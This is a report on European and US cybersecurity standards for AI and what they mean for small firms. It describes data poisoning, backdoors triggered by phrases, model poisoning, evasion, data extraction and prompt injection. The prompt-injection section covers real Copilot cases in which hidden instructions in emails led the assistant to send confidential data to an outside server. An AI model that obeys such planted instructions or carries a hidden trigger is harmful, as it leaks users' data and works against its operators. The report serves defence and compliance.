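# Cybersecurity standards for AI systems and what they ask of small firms

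## What AI security standards are and what they are meant to achieve

AI security standards are documents that set out how to protect artificial intelligence systems from attack. An AI system runs on ordinary computers, so it needs conventional cybersecurity, such as passwords, updates, backups and access limits. It also has weaknesses that ordinary software mostly lacks. An attacker can change what a model learns by slipping false examples into its training data. Because a chatbot acts on the text it reads, an attacker can also hide instructions for it in a document. These AI-specific attacks, which exploit how a model learns or handles input, are the main reason standards bodies and governments have begun to write separate rules for AI.

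Four texts are central to AI security standards. In December 2025, the European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, which sets baseline, or minimum, security requirements for every AI system in its scope. A second European text, prEN 18282, is still a draft and covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which face the strictest product rules in the EU's AI Act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued draft guidance, and ISO/IEC 27090 is a project to develop international guidance on security threats to AI.

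ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) covers even very small organisations. It defines a "developer" as any business or individual that creates or adapts an AI model or system. It excludes academics who build systems purely for research and will never deploy them, but it has no exemption based on size.

### Who writes them

In the strict sense, a standard is a document that sets requirements or gives guidance and has been agreed by a recognised body. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

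The recognised international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint committee on information technology with one subcommittee for AI and another for security. The EU officially recognises three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN and CENELEC share a committee on cybersecurity and data protection (JTC 13) and another on AI (JTC 21), and they can adopt ISO and IEC standards as European standards. ETSI has more than 900 member organisations, including large and small companies, universities and governments.

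National standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany, comment on European drafts and then publish the finished text at home. They had until 30 September 2026 to publish EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. This step distinguishes a European Standard from ETSI's lesser documents, which include technical reports, which only provide information, and technical specifications, which set requirements agreed by ETSI's own members. To turn its specification into a European Standard, ETSI had to consult the national bodies of over 30 countries, according to its *A world first* (2026).

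NIST guidance and government codes of practice are produced differently from agreed standards. NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, drafts its own documents, invites public comment and decides what to change. It has no power to regulate private firms. Codes of practice also come from government departments. National bodies don't have to approve either kind of text or withdraw standards that conflict with it. A small firm may hardly notice the difference, since the advice often overlaps and all of it is voluntary at first. The difference matters once a customer or regulator wants proof, because an agreed standard gives both sides a fixed text to check against.

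The number of organisations writing standards is itself a difficulty. Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) found that almost every standards organisation had started work on AI, "with very little consistency among them". Their study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, cited an inventory of more than 250 documents, which they thought incomplete. They found it almost impossible to read most drafts before publication, so they often had only a title to judge by.

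### What binds a firm and what does not

Standards writers use different verbs for requirements and recommendations. In ETSI documents, "shall" marks a requirement, which a firm has to meet before it can claim to follow the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI does not let its drafters use "must" except when they cite another text directly. Requirements and recommendations often appear side by side. Under EN 304 223, a system operator (ETSI's term for an organisation that embeds or maintains an AI system) shall log what the system and its users do, and should analyse those logs. A firm that keeps logs but never reads them meets the requirement but not the recommendation, although much of the security value comes from reading them.

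A provision worded with "shall" binds only those who have chosen to follow the standard or have promised a customer that they will, and the word does not make the provision law.

A harmonised standard has more legal weight. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write one in support of a particular law and, if the result is satisfactory, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Products that follow the cited standard then have a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A firm may choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to show by other means that its product complies. For a company without a lawyer or a security engineer, this could cost more than following the standard.

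prEN 18282 is intended for this role. EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard, although it is a European Standard and ETSI describes it as aligned with the AI Act and positioned to support the Act's cybersecurity provisions. This alignment may well save work, but it does not create a presumption of conformity, which depends on citation in the Official Journal.

### The aims, and where they pull apart

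ETSI says EN 304 223 is meant to provide "clear baseline security requirements" to everyone in the AI supply chain. The reason for a common minimum is that one company trains a model, a second builds a product on it, a third uses the product, and each depends on precautions it cannot see. When it announced the standard, ETSI (2026) named vendors, integrators and operators as the parties who would share this baseline.

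Standards also have the more modest aim of providing a shared vocabulary, to which Bezombes and colleagues gave surprising weight. Without common terms, they wrote, "the first risk to cybersecurity would be not understanding each other". Their example was data poisoning, which means planting malicious data in a training set. Older software quality standards contain measures against "data manipulation", some of which would help, but a reader searching for "poisoning" would not find it and might conclude that no protection existed.

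The third aim is to support the law. It is the only aim that ETSI links to money, promising businesses lower compliance costs but giving no figure. ETSI has mapped EN 304 223 to the AI Act, NIST's AI profile and Singapore's guidelines, so a firm can in principle reuse work done for one text to comply with another.

Buyers can also write standards into their contracts. Under EN 304 223, a firm that takes on an outside provider shall carry out a due diligence assessment and should ensure that the provider follows the standard. Some buyers already make similar demands in conventional cybersecurity. In DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a British government survey, 11% of businesses required their suppliers to hold some security standard or accreditation. Among large businesses the share was 41%, up from 21% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share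 of businesses with 10 to 49 staff that held Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic security, rose from 5% to 12%. The survey does not prove that the first change caused the second, but one small technology company told interviewers that it was looking into the certificate "purely because clients are asking for it". A voluntary AI standard could reach small firms in the same way, well before any law requires them to follow it.

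These aims can conflict. Buyers and auditors want requirements specific enough to test, but standards committees want text general enough to remain useful when the technology changes, which it may do in the time it takes to agree a European Standard. Bezombes and colleagues traced the problem to research on defences against poisoned data and deceptive inputs, which was still under way and often produced results that could not be compared. Because nobody could say with confidence which defence worked under which conditions, a committee that set a test too early would risk choosing the wrong one.

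Some requirements in EN 304 223 are easy to check and others are not. Developers must release cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of the model components they share, which anybody can verify in minutes. Systems must also "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but the standard does not specify how strong the attacks should be or set a pass mark. ETSI has responded by keeping the standard short and putting the detail in two companion documents that it can revise separately, a guide with worked examples and a specification for assessment. This is sensible, but it leaves a small firm with three documents to read instead of one.

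Setting a common minimum can also conflict with tailoring security to each system. Bezombes and colleagues argued that the right security measures depend on an analysis of the particular system, because attacks vary with the application. EN 304 223 includes elements of both approaches. It requires developers and system operators to analyse the threats to their own systems, and operators then choose controls for the risks they find, taking cost into account among other factors. Many of its other requirements apply whatever the analysis finds, so a firm with a simple, low-risk system must still keep an inventory of its assets and write and test an incident plan.

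### From the 2023 gap study to the European baseline

In March 2023, Bezombes and colleagues published a study of how far existing standards already covered the security of AI. The AI Act was still a proposal, and ETSI's group on securing AI, at work since 2019, had mainly produced reports. They found that existing standards covered AI security only partly. Because AI is in essence software, they argued, general standards for information security (ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002) and quality management (ISO 9001) could reduce many of the risks, provided that somebody wrote guidance on how to apply them to AI.

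They then listed what guidance alone would not fix:

- Organisations had no settled way, in practice, to trace data and AI components through their life cycle.
- Existing standards did not fully reflect how machine learning behaves, above all in their metrics and test procedures.
- No standard adequately described the skills that auditors and testers of AI systems need.
- Some defences were too immature to standardise.

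ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 apply to an organisation as a whole, so a certificate shows that a company manages security but reveals little about whether a given AI system can resist attack.

Guidance on AI security came before the standards. In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart, CISA, issued guidelines for secure AI system development. The British government built on them to draft a voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity, which it consulted on in 2024 and published in January 2025. According to ETSI, the two documents drew comments from hundreds of organisations and government departments in more than 20 countries.

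ETSI turned this material into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. The national bodies' approval procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and EN 304 223 was published that December, with 13 principles spread over five phases from design to end of life. Its British origin is still visible where it explains why end-users are listed as a separate group. There it refers to expectations that "the voluntary Code" places on developers, without naming that code or including it among its references. In January 2026, the UK was preparing to update its code to match the European Standard, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

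Of the gaps listed in ENISA's 2023 study, EN 304 223 makes the most progress on traceability, because it requires developers to record where public training data came from and how they use it. It contains no metrics, and on testers' skills it only recommends using independent testers with relevant technical knowledge. These two gaps, among the harder ones in the study, were left to later documents.

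### The firms that have to use them

Statisticians in Britain and the EU sort businesses by headcount: micro (1 to 9 staff), small (10 to 49), medium (50 to 249) and large (250 or more). In this report, "small firm" means any firm with fewer than 50 staff, so it includes micro businesses. The EU's legal category of small and medium-sized enterprise (SME) is much wider. It includes firms with fewer than 250 staff and either annual turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million, so a rule that favours SMEs may favour a company with 200 employees and its own IT department.

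The share of European businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the EU data portal data.europa.eu. Much of the growth came after 2024, when the Eurostat figure was 13.5%, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Eurostat leaves out micro firms, which have fewer than 10 staff. The breakdown by size in the table comes from a European Commission report covered in The Brussels Times' *EU SMEs climb in 2025, but AI adoption exposes a stark divide*. The security figures come from the British breaches survey, for which interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025.

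| Size class | Uses AI (EU, 2025) | Has an external security provider (UK) | Trained staff in security in the past year (UK) | Has a formal security policy (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro, 1–9 staff | not surveyed | 44% | 14% | 31% |
| Small, 10–49 | 17.0% | 64% | 33% | 52% |
| Medium, 50–249 | 30.4% | 70% | 54% | 75% |
| Large, 250 or more | 55.0% | 42% | 84% | 89% |

Hardly any small firm has a security specialist. The survey team asked for the job title of the person most responsible for cybersecurity. In micro businesses this was usually the chief executive (22%), another senior manager (18%) or the owner (16%), and the person had an IT role in only 3%. In businesses with 10 to 49 staff the most common answer was a general office manager (26%). Job titles are a rough guide, since an office manager may know a good deal about computers. But ETSI states in its standing notice at the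 front of EN 304 223 that the document is solely for "professionals who have the appropriate degree of experience" to interpret it, and most small firms have nobody who fits that description.

Many firms therefore buy in expertise, though they cannot always judge what they are getting. *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025*, a UK government study based on interviews from 2024, found that 49% of businesses lacked basic skills such as setting up a firewall or detecting malware. Of those that outsourced some of their security, 23% were not confident that they could judge whether the provider gave value for money. The study put the share of businesses that outsource at 31%, but the later breaches survey put it at 48%, so the exact level is uncertain.

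Few British businesses have started work on securing AI itself. DSIT and the Home Office found that 31% of British businesses of all sizes were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Only 24% of that group, or about 7% of all businesses, had any practice in place to manage the security risks. Another 38% of the group planned to introduce one within a year, and 31% had no such plans. Lack of skill seems a likelier explanation than indifference. An OECD survey of SMEs, summarised in The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*, found that half named a shortage of skills as their main barrier to adopting AI, and that 26% could not understand the digital rules they were supposed to follow.

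## The attacks the standards address

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to guard, where appropriate, against five kinds of AI-specific attack: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (or model evasion), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), draft standard prEN 18282, follows that list and sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack. A sixth heading covers generative AI, whose best-known weakness is prompt injection.

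*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which NIST published as AI 100-2 E2025, sorts attacks on generative AI by what the attacker can control: the training data, the model itself, the material the model reads while it works, or only the questions put to it. The report sets no requirements, but a small firm can use these categories to check who has each kind of access to its own system. The report does not deal with conventional cybersecurity, so it does not cover a thief who reaches a model with a stolen password.

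### Data poisoning

Crude poisoning of the training data makes a model worse at everything, and the developer usually notices that accuracy has fallen. A backdoor is much harder to spot because the model behaves normally until somebody uses a trigger, such as an odd phrase. The attacker's training examples teach the model to link that trigger with some unwanted behaviour. A backdoor may make a few chosen decisions unreliable or, in a coding assistant, make the programs it helps to write less secure.

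Firewalls and virus scanners offer little protection against data poisoning, because the attacker does not need to break into the firm's computers and the poisoned training examples contain no malicious code. These examples may be web pages that a developer collects along with millions of others.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an impractical volume of text. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns). The larger models trained on proportionally more text. Into the training data, the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents meant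 to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models.

Few small firms train a language model from scratch, but more might fine-tune one, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, training an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, because success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. A firm therefore can't count on more clean data to prevent the attack.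 The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability, so they would probably have passed a routine quality check before release.

The researchers chose the gibberish backdoor partly because it was easy to measure, and more elaborate behaviour may take more documents to implant. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the safety training that commercial models receive. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

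Vassilev and colleagues found only a few documented cases of poisoning outside the laboratory, and they consider it difficult to carry out in practice. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release on Twitter in 2016. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and somebody submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, so that it would misclassify them. All three systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them, so a small firm whose model retrains on customer feedback has the same exposure.

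CEN-CENELEC uses the term more broadly than most. Its definition, adapted from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, also covers tampering with data that a finished model looks up in use, such as a company's price list or help pages. According to a note to the definition, another standard calls this kind of attack "data manipulation". This partly solves the vocabulary problem that ENISA's 2023 study described.

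### Model poisoning

In model poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model, or a ready-made component of one, that others then build on. This takes more than posting text on the web, because the attacker has to publish a model that people want to use or gain access to a supplier's model. A firm that downloads the tampered model may then have a backdoor in its product even if its own training data are clean.

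Conventional scanners can find malicious code in a downloaded model file, and a cryptographic hash can confirm that the file is the one its publisher released. Neither can detect an unwanted behaviour stored across billions of parameters, which nobody can read line by line like a program. Retraining may not remove the behaviour either. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

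They also describe a risk for firms with modest computers. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing its parameters less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Researchers have built models that seem harmless at full size but become harmful after this step, so a firm has to test the compressed version it will run. The evidence on model poisoning comes from experiments like these, and the real cases of poisoning in the NIST catalogue were all data poisoning.

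### Evasion by adversarial examples

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the model's input, not the model itself. CEN-CENELEC defines an adversarial example as an input with a small alteration that makes the system behave in a significantly different and unwanted way. Researchers have caused errors in road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers, and in face recognition systems with printed spectacle frames. The attacker can often choose which wrong decision the system makes, such as accepting a fraudulent claim as genuine.

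The attacker needs only a way to submit inputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods can fool a model whose workings the attacker cannot see, typically with fewer than 1,000 trial queries. Access controls and malware scanners do not stop these attacks because the input is a valid photograph or form from someone entitled to send it.

The best-documented real cases are several years old. In the second half of 2020, the American identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, which several states used when paying unemployment benefits. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of other people. Federal prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get false driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

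In another study, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping or blurring images.

Real attackers have often used cruder methods than researchers do. A wig is not really a "small perturbation", so it fits the draft's definition of an adversarial example poorly, but it does fit the separate definition of model evasion, which covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A firm that tested its system only against invisible noise would miss the kind of attack that ID.me faced.

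### Confidentiality attacks

A trained model holds traces of the data it learned from, and its answers can give them away. CEN-CENELEC groups three main techniques under this heading:

- Model inversion reconstructs sensitive features of the training data from the model's outputs.
- Membership inference works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data came from patients with a rare disease, the answer alone reveals a diagnosis.
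- Model extraction uses many queries to learn how a model works or to build a copy that performs about as well, so the owner loses an asset that may have been expensive to train.

The draft also counts the theft of system prompts, the standing instructions that a business writes to shape how its assistant behaves.

An attacker can carry out most of these attacks just by querying the model, and each query alone can look like ordinary use. A firm may restrict access to its customer database and still expose the contents through a model trained on it, because the database's access rules do not apply to what the model has memorised.

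Vassilev and colleagues report earlier experiments on how much attackers can extract from language models. Some models revealed email addresses at rates above 8%, although they sometimes attributed an address to the wrong person. A small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60% of system prompts with certain combinations of model and data. Attackers generally extract more when they already know part of what they are looking for.

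A simpler leak matters more to most small firms. Many assistants receive private documents along with the user's question to help them answer it. A user who should see only a summary can sometimes get the full text by asking for it.

### Model flaws

The last of the five classes, the exploitation of model flaws, is the most loosely defined. The draft names it in the introduction, and the chapter on testing has a corresponding part on exploiting the model or algorithm. The attacker finds a weakness that the developer left in the system, rather than planting one. This requires time to experiment with the system, and the owner loses whatever protection the flaw undermines.

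One such weakness is arguably a mismatch between what a model can understand and what its safety training covered. Vassilev and colleagues mention an experiment in which chatbots refused a plainly worded request but granted the same request when part of it appeared in an unusual visual form. Security teams normally fix a software flaw by installing a patch that corrects the faulty code. This kind of flaw comes from training, so there may be no faulty code to correct, and only the developer can retrain the model.

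The draft addresses attempts by unauthorised third parties to interfere with a system, so it excludes ordinary mistakes. Other standards cover quality problems, such as a model giving poor answers to honest users.

### Prompt injection

Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as text. When an assistant summarises a letter, the request and the letter reach the model together, and the model has no reliable way to tell which words are instructions it should follow. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a website's database runs a visitor's input as a command.

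In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model, usually to extract private information, get around the developer's restrictions or misuse tools connected to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document, email or web page that the model will read later. The victim of an indirect attack is usually the person using the assistant, who may never see the instructions.

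On 3 December 2026 the security firm Cato Networks described three indirect attacks, which its researchers called ReLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, each began with an email containing hidden instructions, sent to an employee. When Copilot later processed the email as part of a normal request, it could follow the instructions, collect confidential material the employee was allowed to see, and send it to an outside server. The employee did not have to open the email, click a link or approve anything.

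Conventional defences had little to detect, because nobody broke into the employee's account, Copilot had permission to read everything it took, and in two of the three versions the data left through Microsoft's own services. Microsoft's built-in protection against this type of attack also failed. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* quotes the researchers' finding that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement.

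The researchers reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Each flaw therefore stayed open for at least four weeks after the report, and customers could not fix it themselves. Cato knew of no attacks on customers.

The team that found ReLeak had found a similar flaw, EchoLeak, in 2025. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described another that could have allowed data theft after a single click. In August 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a set of flaws that made Copilot leak data when a user opened a malicious link, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

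CoSnitch mainly affected the personal version of Copilot, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft Copilot, il bug CoSnitch svelato dall'assistente stesso*. It could also plant instructions in the assistant's memory, where they influenced later conversations. Changing the password, which many small firms would do first after a suspected break-in, did not remove these instructions. Varonis found no sign that criminals had used the technique.

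These discoveries show that the attack works against a widely used product, but not how often criminals attempt it. They all concern Microsoft's assistants, possibly because those attract more researchers, so the pattern doesn't establish that a rival product is safer.

CoSnitch also shows that the definitions of direct and indirect injection differ. CEN-CENELEC separates the two by the route the instructions take, while Vassilev and colleagues separate them by whether the attacker is the system's main user. An instruction inside a link reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, but an outsider wrote it. It therefore looks direct under CEN-CENELEC's definition and indirect under Vassilev and colleagues' definition, and a firm that reports incidents to customers under both texts could end up classifying it twice.

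### How the three threat lists differ

| Attack | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 | NIST AI 100-2 E2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Defined, for training data only | Own heading; includes data looked up during use | Listed in several forms |
| Model poisoning | Mentioned in passing | Own heading | Listed, including through suppliers |
| Evasion | Defined as "adversarial attack" | Own heading | Listed for predictive AI |
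| Model inversion, membership inference | Both named | Both under confidentiality attacks | Both covered |
| Model extraction | Described as reverse engineering | Under confidentiality attacks | Covered |
| Model flaws | Not named | Own heading | No such class |
| Direct prompt injection | Not named | Defined | Listed |
| Indirect prompt injection | Named once, in the introduction | Defined | Listed |
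| Overloading a model with costly requests | Not named | No heading of its own | Listed |

For a small firm, the weakest entry is EN 304 223's on prompt injection. The standard cites indirect prompt injection as a reason AI needs special attention, but never mentions it again. The duty to withstand adversarial attacks probably covers it, because the standard's definition of such attacks includes any specially crafted input that produces unintended outcomes. But its examples of threats to consider are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. A firm that only uses a chatbot could work through all three and overlook the attack most likely to affect it. The introduction also lists "model obfuscation" as a risk without explaining the term, which does not appear in NIST's index.

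The draft for high-risk systems defines both forms of prompt injection but mostly covers the five classes from the AI Act. Measures against those fill about eleven pages, while the part on generative AI is about one page long and has no separate headings for categories such as prevention and detection.

NIST has the longest list of attacks and updates it from time to time. EN 304 223 refers to the 2023 edition, although the current edition came out in March 2025, nine months before the standard was published. Firms that use NIST's code numbers for attacks should check for corrections, because NIST has noted an error on the first page of the index in Vassilev and colleagues.

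### Which attacks matter most to a small firm

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave open how an organisation should weigh these attacks, and both European texts leave it to each firm's own analysis. The attacks can be roughly ranked by how easily an outsider can mount them and what the firm would lose. The table does this for three imaginary firms: an accountancy practice whose staff use a hosted chatbot, a letting agency that has connected a hosted model to its email and files, and a software company that trains its own model to screen job applications. The ranking is a judgement, since there is evidence of what attackers can do but little on how often they target small firms.

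| Priority | Accountancy practice (hosted chatbot) | Letting agency (hosted model and own data) | Software company (trains a model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Evasion |
| Second | Confidentiality attacks | Confidentiality attacks, often through direct prompt injection | Data poisoning |
| Third | Model flaws | Poisoning of its own files | Confidentiality attacks |
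| Lower | Direct prompt injection, poisoning, evasion | Model flaws, model poisoning, evasion | Model poisoning, model flaws, prompt injection |

Prompt injection and data leaks are the top priorities for the accountancy practice and the letting agency. To poison the hosted model, an attacker would have to get hundreds of documents into the supplier's training data and hope that the backdoor survived everything the supplier did afterwards. An attacker attempting indirect prompt injection may need only to send an email, and both firms handle documents from strangers every day. The assistant can also read the firms' client information, which is most of what they have to lose. Poisoning is still possible, but it is mainly a risk for the supplier to manage because neither firm can inspect the model.

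The practice has less at stake than the agency as long as its own chatbot receives only what staff paste into it. But once an employee connects the chatbot to a mailbox or shared drive, a hidden instruction in one document can reach all the others, and the practice faces the same risk as the agency.

If tenants can question the agency's assistant, they can also try to get other people's details out of it. Outsiders may be able to add to the files it searches, for example by sending in forms. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a single crafted document in such a collection was enough to manipulate a model's answers.

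For the software company, evasion comes first because every applicant sends input to the model and wants a favourable result. Data poisoning comes second because applicants wrote the past applications used to train the model. It would rank higher if the model retrained automatically on new applications, and model poisoning would rank higher if the company started from a downloaded model. The past applications also contain personal details that the model might reveal to the employers who use it. Prompt injection ranks low only if the model works from structured data such as years of experience. If the company uses a language model that reads each CV as text, an applicant can hide instructions in the CV, and prompt injection becomes the first priority for this company too.

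## Working out which documents apply to a firm

Which document a firm should open first depends on what it does with AI, where it sells, whether EU law treats the system as high-risk, and what its contracts promise. The answers can differ between systems in the same firm. The software company in the last example may train a high-risk model for its customers and also let its staff use a hosted chatbot, so it should go through these questions separately for each system.

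### A decision procedure

A promise to a customer binds the firm immediately, while most of the legal duties start in late 2027 or 2028, so it makes sense to start with the contract.

1. Does a customer's contract or tender name a standard? If so, open that standard, in the edition the contract names. Then carry on, because a contract never replaces a legal duty.
2. Does the firm sell the system in the EU, use it there, or supply results that people use there? If not, go to question 5.
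3. Is the system high-risk under the AI Act?
   - If the firm sells it or puts it into service under its own name, open the draft prEN 18282, with Article 15 of the Act beside it.
   - If the firm only uses it at work, open the provider's instructions for use.
   - If it is not high-risk, go to question 4.
4. Does the firm sell the system in the EU as software that customers install, or inside a device? If so, open Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. If not, go to question 5.
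5. What does the firm do with the AI?
   - If it uses a hosted chatbot as it comes, with nothing connected, open the supplier's contract and security terms.
   - If it embeds a model in a product or connects one to its own files or email, open EN 304 223 at the requirements for system operators.
   - If it adapts or trains a model, open EN 304 223 at the requirements for developers.
   - If it sells outside Europe, open the buyer's national document: NIST's AI profile for the United States, or one of the Asian texts described below.

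EN 304 223 is the default standard because it is finished, covers firms of every size and is free. The Estonian catalogue page for ETSI's *EVS-EN 304 223 V2.1.1* (2025) links to a download.

The accountancy practice needs only its supplier's contract until somebody connects the chatbot to a mailbox. It then also needs EN 304 223. The letting agency needs EN 304 223 from the start. If it began using its assistant to score the creditworthiness of prospective tenants in the EU, question 3 would apply, because the AI Act lists that use as high-risk. The software company starts with prEN 18282 if it sells in the EU, and with EN 304 223 if it sells only in Britain.

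A contract that mentions only "the European AI security standard" is worth querying before signing, because the phrase could mean either of two texts. One of them, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. According to its cover, it may change without notice and should not be referred to as a European Standard. A customer who wants it anyway should name the May 2026 version.

### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

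A system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. The first is that the AI is a safety component of a product covered by product safety law, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and an outside body must assess the product. The second is that the system has a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

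In May 2026, the European Commission issued draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary of the guidelines, the provider's intended purpose determines a system's status, even before anyone uses it. A high-risk system keeps that status even if a person checks each result. Dividing the work between several linked systems doesn't remove the status either, because the guidelines treat systems with a joint purpose as one.

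Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm are exempt. A provider that relies on this exemption must write down its reasoning before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile individuals never qualify, which rules out most software for screening job applicants.

The EU narrowed the product safety route in July 2026 when it amended the AI Act. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI used only for convenience, automation, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a separate regime. Small machine builders will have to follow AI requirements that the Commission is due to add to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. They may use the AI Act's harmonised standards to meet those requirements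 until machinery has its own standards.

The most likely mistake for a small firm is to become a provider without noticing. A firm that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants has changed the system's purpose, so under the Act it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier must normally give the firm documentation and technical help, but under the Omnibus it has no such duty if it has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A firm planning such a change should check the supplier's terms for that statement before writing any code.

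### What Article 15(5) requires

Article 15(5) of the AI Act sets out the cybersecurity duty, which requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. For AI-specific weaknesses, they must include, "where appropriate", measures against the five kinds of attack that prEN 18282 uses as headings.

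The paragraph sets no threshold for compliance and names no particular defence, so two providers could protect similar systems in different ways and both comply, as long as each can justify its choice. A company with a security team may welcome this freedom, but a firm of twelve people has to work out for itself what "appropriate" means and defend its answer to an authority. A harmonised standard would spare it much of that work.

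Even when finished, prEN 18282 may not cover all of Article 15(5), which applies to system vulnerabilities in general. An attacker can alter a model's outputs by stealing an administrator's password as well as by poisoning its training data. CEN-CENELEC leaves conventional cybersecurity out of the draft and refers readers to other standards for it. The European Commission noted in its request for the standards that the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a cited standard covers. A provider could therefore follow prEN 18282 fully and still have to show separately that its servers and accounts are secure. Annex ZA, at the back of the draft, sets out which parts of the Act the standard is meant to cover, so it is a good page to read first.

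### Why EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity

The presumption of conformity depends on citation in the Official Journal, and the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it cites a standard only after requesting it, reviewing it and adopting a formal decision. EN 304 223 has not gone through these steps. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards, including the one on cybersecurity. The Estonian catalogue lists "None" under "Directives or regulations" for EN 304 223. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated on 21 October 2026, counted one harmonised standard for the Act so far, and it was not EN 304 223.

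EN 18286 covers quality management for providers of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard changes rather little for cybersecurity, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that "this standard changes everything". It concerns how a provider organises its work, so following it creates no presumption that a model can withstand an attack.

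A provider may still use EN 304 223 as evidence to show an authority that it followed a recognised European standard with requirements on threats, logging and incident plans. But the provider has to explain, point by point, why meeting the standard is enough for a high-risk system. This may be hard because the standard sets only minimum requirements.

### The dates, and what to rely on until prEN 18282 is ready

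The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which the European Parliament and Council published on 24 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The dates apply to firms that use high-risk systems as well as those that provide them.

A provider that has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date may also go on supplying identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This helps manufacturers of fixed equipment more than software firms, because retraining or replacing a model could well count as a significant change. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

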